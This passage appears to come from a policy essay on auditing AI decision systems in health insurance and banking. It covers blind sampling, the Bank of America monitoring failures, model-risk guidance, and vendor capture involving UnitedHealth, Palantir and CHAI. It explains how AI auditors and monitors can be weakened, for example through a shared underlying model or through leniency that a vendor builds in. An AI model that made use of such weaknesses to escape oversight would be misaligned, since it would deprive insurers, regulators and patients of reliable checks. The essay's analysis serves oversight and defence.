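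The reviewers also shouldn't know that the AI auditor has passed every file they see, because people who expect to find nothing may stop looking carefully. The insurer could mix in a few hundred claims that the auditor had objected to, and some with errors planted on purpose. These would test the reviewers too, so the insurer would learn something about the last check in the chain without adding another above it.

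A sample of 3,000 can miss a serious problem that affects few people. If the system wrongly denied treatment to 200 patients with a rare disease, the chance that none of them appeared in the sample would be about 53%. Even if the reviewer found no errors, more than 900 could remain among the claims the auditor passed. An insurer worried about a particular disease or group of patients should sample those claims separately.

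Human reviewers who read only the insurer's file will also miss errors that come from missing documents. For a small part of the sample, the insurer could ask the clinic for the complete record or phone the patient. This takes more time, but no other part of the review could show how often the files are incomplete.

### When clinicians disagree

A blind review needs correct answers to compare against, but doctors may disagree on them, partly because they may be answering different questions. One doctor may ask whether she would have ordered the knee scan, while another asks whether the request met the insurer's criteria. The insurer should ask reviewers first whether the request met the criteria, and then separately whether the criteria are medically reasonable, because a bad policy and a badly applied one need different corrections.

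Each doctor should answer before hearing from the others, since a senior colleague can easily sway a discussion. If they still disagree, the insurer shouldn't use a majority vote to hide the disagreement. Suppose three doctors review 3,000 passed claims, agree that 20 decisions were wrong, and split over another 60. The error rate is 0.7% counting only the unanimous cases and 2.7% counting the disputed ones too. The insurer should report both figures to avoid overstating how certain the doctors are.

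The insurer can also compare how often the AI auditor disagrees with doctors to how often doctors disagree with each other. If two doctors disagree about 8% of borderline requests, an auditor that disagrees with each of them about 8% of the time may be doing about as well as another doctor would. The insurer should still count unanimous errors, since an auditor could disagree with doctors at an ordinary rate yet be wrong on cases that every doctor finds easy.

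The patient needs a decision in the meantime. A knee scan carries little medical risk, so a payer could reasonably approve it whenever qualified doctors disagree. For an operation with serious risks, asking a specialist who hasn't seen the case would make more sense. The payer should have a written policy on who gets the benefit of the doubt, instead of leaving that to whichever model reads the file. If many of the disagreements concern the same sentence in the criteria, the payer should rewrite that sentence.

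### How the checks failed at Bank of America

On 13 October 2026, FinCEN imposed a $1.2 billion penalty on Bank of America, which admitted that it had wilfully broken anti-money-laundering law between January 2018 and July 2025. The case concerns automated monitoring, not AI that audits other AI. Crowley and Priamursky (2026), in *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy*, write that the bank's systems followed fixed rules and that it is unclear whether the bank used AI at all. But the bank had several layers of checks, and the government's findings describe what went wrong at each.

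#### The threshold

The bank's monitoring system, called Event Processor, gave points to alerts and added them up for each customer. It opened a case only if the total reached 20 points within 13 months. According to Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), the bank first set this threshold by "stakeholder judgment" and kept it until December 2023. Some high-risk factors earned only one point. Crowley and Priamursky add that the bank gave certain exempt customers zero points for signs of structuring. If the restaurant owner had been one of them, her three $9,000 deposits would have added nothing to her score.

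In another shortcut, once an analyst had cleared an alert as a false alarm, the system automatically released later payments that matched the same criteria. One wrong clearance could therefore let through any number of similar payments without anyone reviewing them.

#### The validation warnings

The bank found the problem through its own tests. In groups of alerts that scored just below 20 points, 38% to 45% warranted a suspicious activity report. If the threshold had been in the right place, few alerts just below it should have warranted one. The tests served roughly the same purpose as a blind sample of passed claims would at an insurer.

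The bank then made Event Processor less sensitive by reducing its risk weights overall in a 2021 recalibration. It described the exercise in terms of "case load reduction" and a "permissible" loss of reports. For most of the period, the bank had no objective limit on how many suspicious cases it was willing to miss. In 2023, the head of its financial crimes work told a senior manager to repeat a test that had exposed gaps. The conclusion of the repeat test was that the system was "working as intended".

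After the bank finally lowered the threshold, it did a one-time search of its past transactions and found that it had failed to file nearly 8,900 required reports, covering almost $4 billion.

#### The investigators

The bank expected the lower threshold to double its investigations and projected that it would need about 750 more employees. UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* (2026) puts the increase at about 16,000 investigations a month. That is about 21 a month for each new employee, or roughly six hours per investigation.

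At the $100,000 a year assumed earlier for a reviewer, 750 people would have cost $75 million a year, or about $450 million over the six years before the bank changed the threshold. FinCEN likewise found that the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs. The penalty was much larger, but a bank that put its chance of being caught at one in three would have faced an expected penalty of $400 million and could still have expected to save money.

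The bank also had too few people to handle the cases its system did find. Crowley and Priamursky report that from 2019 to 2023, between 18% and 44% of the suspicious activity the system captured never reached an investigator, and that 200,000 alerts had nobody assigned to them in 2024. *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026), a monthly summary from the same law firm, Lowenstein Sandler, instead describes the 18% to 44% as activity the bank didn't report. The two descriptions differ because an investigator may review a case and decide not to report it, but on either one, much of the activity was dropped after the software had found it.

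Even when staff recognised a risk, others could overrule them. In 2022, compliance staff recommended closing the accounts of a customer the subject of more than 100 money laundering cases. The team that managed the relationship objected that the customer was "a large and valued client", and the bank adopted a plan to reduce the risk instead.

#### Internal audit and the regulators

Internal audit should have noticed that the bank was ignoring its own tests, but IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties* (2026) reports that internal audits failed to identify longstanding concerns that regulators later uncovered. For several years, subpoenas, police inquiries and other external events prompted more than a third of the bank's investigations. Such events can help a bank check its monitoring, but here they prompted many investigations that the monitoring should have prompted.

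The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, acted in December 2024, almost seven years after the start of the violations that FinCEN describes. OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) found faults in the bank's thresholds, staffing, independent testing and internal audit. The bank neither admitted nor denied these findings. The order required outside consultants to assess the compliance programme, validate the monitoring system and review past transactions. The bank could propose the consultants, but the OCC could object to them. The consultant assessing the programme also had to send the government's examiner every draft it sent the bank, at the same time, which makes it harder for a bank to have a report softened before a regulator reads it.

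Regulators found that, more than a year later, the bank was still failing to pass suspicious activity to its investigators. In October 2026, the OCC imposed a $750 million penalty, its largest ever, which FinCEN counted towards the $1.2 billion. The bank replied that it had "invested billions of dollars in technology" and was far along with the repairs, according to Business Today's *Bank of America hit by $1.2 billion penalty*.

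Another auditor would probably have made little difference at Bank of America if the same managers had received its reports. The below-threshold tests had already found the misses, but the managers who would have had to pay for more investigators could ignore the results or order a new test. A company that tests its AI auditor with seeded errors or blind samples would have the same weakness. The company could reduce the risk by sending the results to the board, the regulator and management at the same time, and by deciding beforehand what error rate will force a change.

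The bank isn't alone in leaving a known fault in place. InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* (2026) describes a flaw in monitoring software that Merrill knew about and left uncorrected for years. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke reports that another broker-dealer paid $125 million after its failure to repair monitoring faults identified in a 2018 order left more than 50,000 foreign currency wires unmonitored. These cases are not a fair sample of financial companies, because those that promptly correct the faults their tests reveal are less likely to be fined.

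### What US guidance asks banks to check

American banks have had official guidance on model validation since 2011. In April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with shorter, more flexible guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the new guidance covers how banks develop, validate and monitor models, including those they buy from vendors. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

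The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", so it would not cover an AI auditor built on a language model. It also excludes software that applies fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Event Processor may have been such a system, since the bank first set its threshold by judgement. A bank could therefore use a language model to audit a rule-based monitoring system, and the guidance would cover neither. It would still cover a conventional statistical model that scores transactions.

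Even where the guidance applies, it isn't binding, and the agencies say they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They also withdrew a 2021 statement about models used against money laundering. The 2024 order against Bank of America had referred the bank to both that statement and the 2011 guidance for how to handle validation results. The order remained in force.

Supporters of the change can reasonably argue that detailed rules for language models would soon be out of date, and that the old guidance did not prevent what happened at Bank of America. The bank had validated its system repeatedly but mishandled the results. The law that FinCEN enforced in October also applies whatever software a bank uses. But the penalty came years after the missed reports, whereas good guidance might help a bank find out whether its AI auditor works before relying on it.

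In April, the agencies said they planned to publish a request for information "in the near future" about how banks manage models, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request asks banks and the public for comments and creates no new duties, so any guidance based on the answers would take longer. A bank that buys an AI auditor before then has to decide for itself how to test the auditor, and remains liable for any suspicious activity reports it fails to file.

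## What happens when a few companies supply both the decisions and the audits

When a bank or insurer wants help testing an AI auditor, the firms with the most experience may also sell the systems that the auditor is supposed to check. Critics worry that this will lead to *capture*, in which companies control their own oversight. Capture could happen in three ways. One company could sell an insurer both a decision system and the auditor that checks it. Competing companies could sell auditors that all run on the same few language models. Or dominant companies could write the audit standards and supply the people who certify the auditors.

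### One company on both sides

Suppose a vendor earns $10 million a year from an insurer's decision system and $1 million a year from auditing it. If an honest audit would raise the chance of losing the larger contract by 15 percentage points, it would cost the vendor an average of $1.5 million, more than the audit fee. The vendor could weaken the audit without ordering the auditing team to be lenient, by assigning its best engineers to other products.

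Evidence from accounting is mixed. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company. But in a 2002 study of struggling companies, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found that auditors who earned more from other services were no less likely to warn that a client might fail. One explanation is that an accounting firm that misses a bankruptcy will face lawsuits and lose other clients. The vendor of an AI auditor has less to fear, because the problems its system misses may never be discovered.

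#### UnitedHealth's products and patents

UnitedHealth Group has a part in almost every stage of a health claim. Harvard's Ash Center describes it as the largest insurer and the largest employer of physicians, and its subsidiary Optum sells technology to payers and providers. In 2025, Optum launched Optum Real, an AI claims system that immediately tells providers whether a patient's plan covers a service, according to Becker's *14 payer AI moves in 2025*. UnitedHealthcare says Optum Real halves the time spent reviewing clinical documents. A clinic that learned of a missing document before billing could avoid a needless denial, but it would be relying on the payer's sister company to tell it what the payer will accept.

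The systems in UnitedHealth subsidiaries' patent filings would go much further, because they could write, decide, appeal and review a prior authorization request. HEALTH CARE un-covered's summary of a white paper by the Center for Health & Democracy Education Fund acknowledges that patents do not prove that anyone has deployed the technology. Companies patent many ideas they never build, and these four functions may never have been part of one product. A contract, a product manual or the log of a real claim would be much better evidence of deployment.

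If one company ran all four steps, appeals would be a weaker check on its decisions. At present, the person who appeals wants a different outcome and can look for new evidence. Software that searched only the records it had used for the original request would miss the knee patient's physiotherapy letter again. The appeal would fail, and the insurer could report that its decision had been upheld on review. An independent reviewer might still find the letter, but only Medicare Advantage automatically sends upheld denials to one.

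When Stateline asked UnitedHealth about oversight, a representative pointed to the company's AI Review Board, whose clinicians, scientists and other experts review its models for accuracy and fairness. Such a board can find real faults, but because UnitedHealth runs it, its approval can't show whether the company is checking itself properly.

#### The company behind Virtix

WISeR, Medicare's trial of AI-assisted prior authorization, may have a similar conflict in Washington state, where Virtix Health is the contractor. Eric Gardner of the media organisation More Perfect Union tried to find out who owned Virtix. Gardner and Schuman's *We Exposed the New AI Scheme to Deny Your Healthcare* describes how his search led to a utility bill from India. The bill and later records indicated that Virtix was functionally the same company as CorroHealth, which helps both payers and providers manage billing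 and payment, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. Neither company responded to Gardner, nor did the two private equity firms he linked to Virtix, Carlyle Group and Patient Square Capital.

If Gardner is right, the company that judges providers' Medicare requests also sells services to providers. This doesn't show that CorroHealth's clients get better treatment, but CMS could check by comparing their approval rates with other providers' rates for similar requests. It would need a list of the clients, which is a good reason to require contractors to disclose their owners and affiliates before the government hires them.

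### Palantir's part in the Arizona trial

Palantir, best known for its work for the military and immigration authorities, sells software that combines an organisation's data and helps its staff act on it. Its part in WISeR emerged from CMS records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) obtained through a lawsuit. The records include 66 companies' applications to take part, according to EFF's page about the case. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced the release of more than 800 further pages in October.

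CMS chose a company called Zyter for Arizona. Palantir is one of the four companies in the group that runs Zyter's part of the trial, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. Zyter wrote in its application that Palantir "provides mission critical software infrastructure for CMS" and also serves multiple insurers, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Trove of Documents Exposes Secret Palantir Role in Medicare's AI Pilot Program*. Another document lists Humana, Cigna and Blue Shield of California as customers for Palantir's "AI-driven decision-making solutions", and HEALTH CARE un-covered adds Aetna.

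Companies made these claims while competing for a government contract, so they had a reason to make their partners sound important. "Decision-making" is also vague, and could mean deciding claims or planning call-centre staffing. The article in Common Dreams, a campaigning outlet, includes no reply from Palantir or the insurers. Think Global Health's *AI Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* reports that only one of the trial's six contractors, Humata Health, answered questions in any depth. Humata said CMS was better placed to give figures on denials, and Cohere Health also referred questions to CMS.

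Palantir has customers elsewhere in the system too. *Peter Thiel's Palantir Is Inside U.S. Healthcare*, a critical account by Lullove, lists contracts with hospital groups including HCA Healthcare and Cleveland Clinic. Palantir's work at Tampa General Hospital has grown to include managing bills and payments. In 2022, the US health department signed a five-year, $90 million agreement that lets its agencies, including CMS, use Palantir's Foundry software without a separate competition each time. Health care made up only about 7% of Palantir's revenue in 2024, according to AFSC (2026), a Quaker group that campaigns against the company's work.

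Palantir may therefore supply hospitals that send bills, insurers that pay them, a contractor that reviews requests and the agency that oversees the contractor. But nothing in the published accounts of the records shows that Palantir chooses which Arizona requests to deny, or that CMS uses Palantir's software to audit Zyter. If CMS did, and the software lost pages when it imported faxed medical records, Zyter's reviewers and CMS's auditors would read the same incomplete files and agree with each other, so the audit could miss the problem. CMS could test for this by getting a few hundred records directly from clinics and comparing them with the software's files.

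The trial has shown how dependent a public agency can become on a supplier. About a month before launch, Innovaccer, the contractor in Ohio, warned CMS that its software was not ready. According to EFF, CMS had decided not to delay the launch, and Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software worked. CMS had no second contractor in Ohio to take over.

### Many auditors, few models

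An insurer can buy its decision system and its auditor from different vendors and still end up with the same language model in both. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, a 2026 essay on a European Commission forum, argues that AI developers profit both from the systems that companies deploy and from oversight tools built on the same models. The essay compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated those securities.

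This comparison fits a vendor that audits its own product better than a developer that rents its model to an independent auditor. A rating agency risked losing a client if it gave a bad rating, but a model developer usually gets paid for the amount of text its model processes, whether or not the auditor objects to a decision. The essay also includes no measurements of how often AI oversight tools fail. Still, shared models have a drawback even if every company is honest.

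Suppose ten insurers each use an AI auditor, and each auditor has a 10% chance of misreading a new rule about physiotherapy at home. On average, one insurer in ten will get the rule wrong. If the auditors' errors are unrelated, most insurers will usually get it right, and a state examiner who compares them will notice any that differ. If all ten auditors run on the same model and make the same errors, there is a 10% chance that every insurer gets the rule wrong. The examiner would then have no outlier to investigate, and a patient who changes insurers would have the same request denied again.

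### What regulators have measured in finance

Regulators have better figures on supplier concentration for banks than for health insurers. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 financial firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Outside suppliers had built a third of the firms' AI uses, up from 17% two years earlier. When firms named their suppliers, the top three in each category accounted for 73% of mentions for cloud, 44% for models and 33% for data.

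These figures count how often firms named each supplier, so a bank that used a model for one minor chatbot counted as much as a bank that used it to monitor every payment. They are also two years old and don't cover AI auditors separately. The survey's most worrying result for an auditor may be that 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because somebody else had built it. Such a bank may not know whether its monitoring system and its auditor use the same model.

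The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, listed dependence on a few suppliers among the main risks of AI in a 2024 report. In October 2025 it reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring such risks and lacked good data. Without data on how many banks depend on the same model, a regulator can't tell how many would miss a crime that the model fails to detect.

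#### The accounting firms

Banks often turn to the large accounting firms for help. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC audit nearly all of the biggest listed companies in the United States. They also advise companies on building AI, and KPMG promotes AI that drafts suspicious activity reports. The same firms have begun to sell assurance that AI works as it should.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars a firm from designing financial information systems for a company whose accounts it audits. Professional standards also require firms to be independent when they do formal assurance work. But a firm can build a monitoring system for one bank and then audit a similar system at another, where a critical finding would reflect badly on its own design. It can also sell a less formal review as consulting, which those independence rules may not cover.

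With only four firms of this size, a large bank can run out of independent ones. If one firm audits the bank's accounts, another designed its monitoring system and a third advises it on compliance, only one is left. Smaller firms could do the work, though a bank may doubt that they have the staff.

Accounting firms' use of AI gives some reason for caution. In June 2025, the UK's Financial Reporting Council reported that the six largest British accounting firms did not formally monitor how their automated tools, some of which use AI, affected audit quality. The tools may well have improved the audits, but the firms lacked the data to show it.

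### The fight over the Coalition for Health AI

In American health care, the argument about who should write the standards has centred on the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by people from the Mayo Clinic, Duke, Stanford and other institutions. Microsoft, Google and Amazon joined it. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in January 2024, proposed a network of laboratories to test health AI. Several CHAI leaders co-wrote it, as did two federal officials, including one from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

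The supporters mainly argued that most hospitals cannot test AI themselves. A small rural hospital might have nobody who could tell whether a model that worked at Stanford would work for its own patients. A shared laboratory with records from many hospitals could find out, and the developer wouldn't have to repeat the test for every customer.

Republican members of Congress objected in 2024 that the plan would give large companies power over their competitors. A start-up might have to pay a laboratory run by a hospital group or technology company that sold a rival product. The laboratory could learn how the start-up's product worked, and could delay or fail it. The large companies could also write standards that their own products already met.

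CHAI replied that it had about 3,000 member organisations, including start-ups, and that it would certify the laboratories, not run them. Its draft rules of October 2024 required each laboratory to disclose conflicts of interest with the developers it tested. A start-up would therefore have learned if the laboratory testing it was also a competitor, but that laboratory might still have done the testing.

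The government did not adopt the plan. In October 2025, Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of the health department, told Politico that the department did not support CHAI. By then the coalition had published voluntary guidance with the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals. This kept the large companies from becoming official gatekeepers, but small hospitals still lacked a public laboratory that could test AI for them. The guidance could also become hard to refuse if the Joint Commission made it a condition of accreditation.

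Becker's reports that UnitedHealth Group, a large payer, appointed Michael Pencina as its chief AI scientist in 2025. Pencina helped found CHAI and was an author of the *JAMA* proposal while he worked at Duke. The appointment shows that few people have the expertise to write such standards, and that the companies subject to the standards want to employ them. It is not evidence that UnitedHealth shaped the proposal, which he wrote before he took the job.

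### The case for large suppliers

A large supplier sees errors that a small one might never notice. An error that affects one claim in 100,000 appears about ten times a year at an insurer that decides a million claims a year, but about 500 times a year at a supplier that serves 50 such insurers. The supplier can then correct the error for all 50 insurers.

Large suppliers can also spread the cost of testing across insurers. A check of 5,000 files, at an hour per file and $200 an hour, costs $1 million. That is $10 per claim for an insurer that decides 100,000 claims a year. If 20 insurers of that size could share the results, the cost would fall to 50 cents per claim. They would still need some tests of their own, because their criteria and records differ.

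A large company can afford more security staff, but an attack on it affects more people, which weakens the security argument for relying on a few suppliers. In February 2024, criminals broke into Change Healthcare, a claims-processing company that UnitedHealth owns. The attack exposed information about roughly 190 million people and disrupted payments to providers across the United States for weeks.

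Common standards have clearer benefits. If every insurer recorded its decisions in the same format, a state examiner could compare them without learning a new system for each insurer. But a public body could require a common format without letting one supplier provide both the decisions and the audits. Most arguments for large suppliers support hiring an experienced company to make the decisions or to audit them, but they give an insurer much less reason to hire the same company for both.

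### Four possible remedies

#### Separating the two businesses

A government could forbid a company to audit a decision system that it or an affiliate sells. A federal judge ordered a related separation in 2022, allowing UnitedHealth to buy Change Healthcare on condition that it sell ClaimsXten, Change's software for checking claims before payment. UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum already sold a competing product. The judge rejected the government's argument that UnitedHealth would misuse its rivals' data, partly because the company had internal barriers to sharing it and would lose customers if it broke their trust.

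The case shows that claims-checking software can be separated from a larger company. But the government could ask for the sale only because UnitedHealth was buying a competitor. When a company develops its own auditor, there is no purchase for a court to review. Separation also wouldn't help if the new owner ran its auditor on the same model as the decision system.

#### Disclosing the underlying model

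Vendors could tell insurers and regulators which model and version each product uses and who supplies its data. This would cost little and is the obvious first step against hidden dependence on a few models. The Center for Health & Democracy Education Fund has gone further, calling on insurers to publish every vendor agreement that involves patients' data.

*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) points out that disclosure works only if readers have the time and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative if they dislike what they learn. The paper is about AI agents that act for consumers, but the same limits apply to a patient who learns that Palantir software handled her request and can't change insurers until next year. A state insurance department is better placed because it can hire experts and demand changes. It would still need to measure shared errors directly, because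 models with no known link sometimes make nearly identical mistakes.

#### Public auditors

A public auditor doesn't have to please the companies it audits, but it may still depend on them for software. A health department that already rents Palantir's platform would find it convenient to use the same platform for audits. Public auditors could avoid this dependence by drawing their samples from providers' original records and having people read part of each sample.

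Public audits also need consequences. CMS can reduce a WISeR contractor's pay for slow or inaccurate decisions, but EFF found that a low quality score reduces payments by only 5 to 10%. A contractor that would have earned $10 million would lose at most $1 million, and might earn more than that from extra denials.

#### Liability and a duty of loyalty

Liability may work better when one company supplies both the system that decides claims and the one that audits it, because that company can't blame another vendor for a wrong denial, though it might still blame the insurer. But it would also hold most of the evidence about what went wrong, so the law would have to require it to keep the logs and hand them over.

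Genasci Smith and colleagues propose that companies that develop or deploy AI agents should owe their users a duty of loyalty, which would require them to act in the user's best interests without undisclosed conflicts. For an AI auditor of health claims, the user is normally the insurer, and a vendor loyal to the insurer might decide that its client wanted a lenient audit. To help patients, the law would have to extend the duty to them. In banking, the law would have to extend it to customers whom the bank wrongly reports and to victims of crimes the bank misses.

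### How to tell capture from concentration

A market with four suppliers is concentrated, but its audits may still be honest. To show capture, an investigator would need evidence that the suppliers' interests had changed what the audits found or what happened after the audits.

The investigator could test a company that sells both products by giving its auditor 400 known errors from the company's own decision system and 400 equally difficult ones from competitors' systems. Suppose the auditor missed 20% of the errors from its own company's system and 5% of the rest. That gap is too large to be chance, but it could come from favouritism or from the auditor and the decision system running on the same model. The investigator could then repeat the test with an independent company's auditor that runs on that model. If that auditor also missed 20% and 5%, the model would be the likely cause. If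 it missed 5% of both, the investigator should look at how the first company designed and instructed its auditor.

For certification, the investigator could compare products with the same measured error rate. If products from the companies that wrote the standard passed far more often than products from other companies, the certifier would have to explain why. The investigator could also compare successive drafts of the standard. Suppose the first draft allowed an auditor to miss 5% of wrong denials, a member company's product missed 12%, and the final version allowed 15% after that company objected. The company might have had a good technical reason, but the certifier should have to publish it.

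Internal documents may be the best evidence, because they can show why a company made its auditor more lenient. Nobody has published either such documents about an AI auditor or the tests described here. The public records on Palantir, UnitedHealth and CHAI show concentration and conflicts of interest, but not that any of the three has changed the result of an audit.
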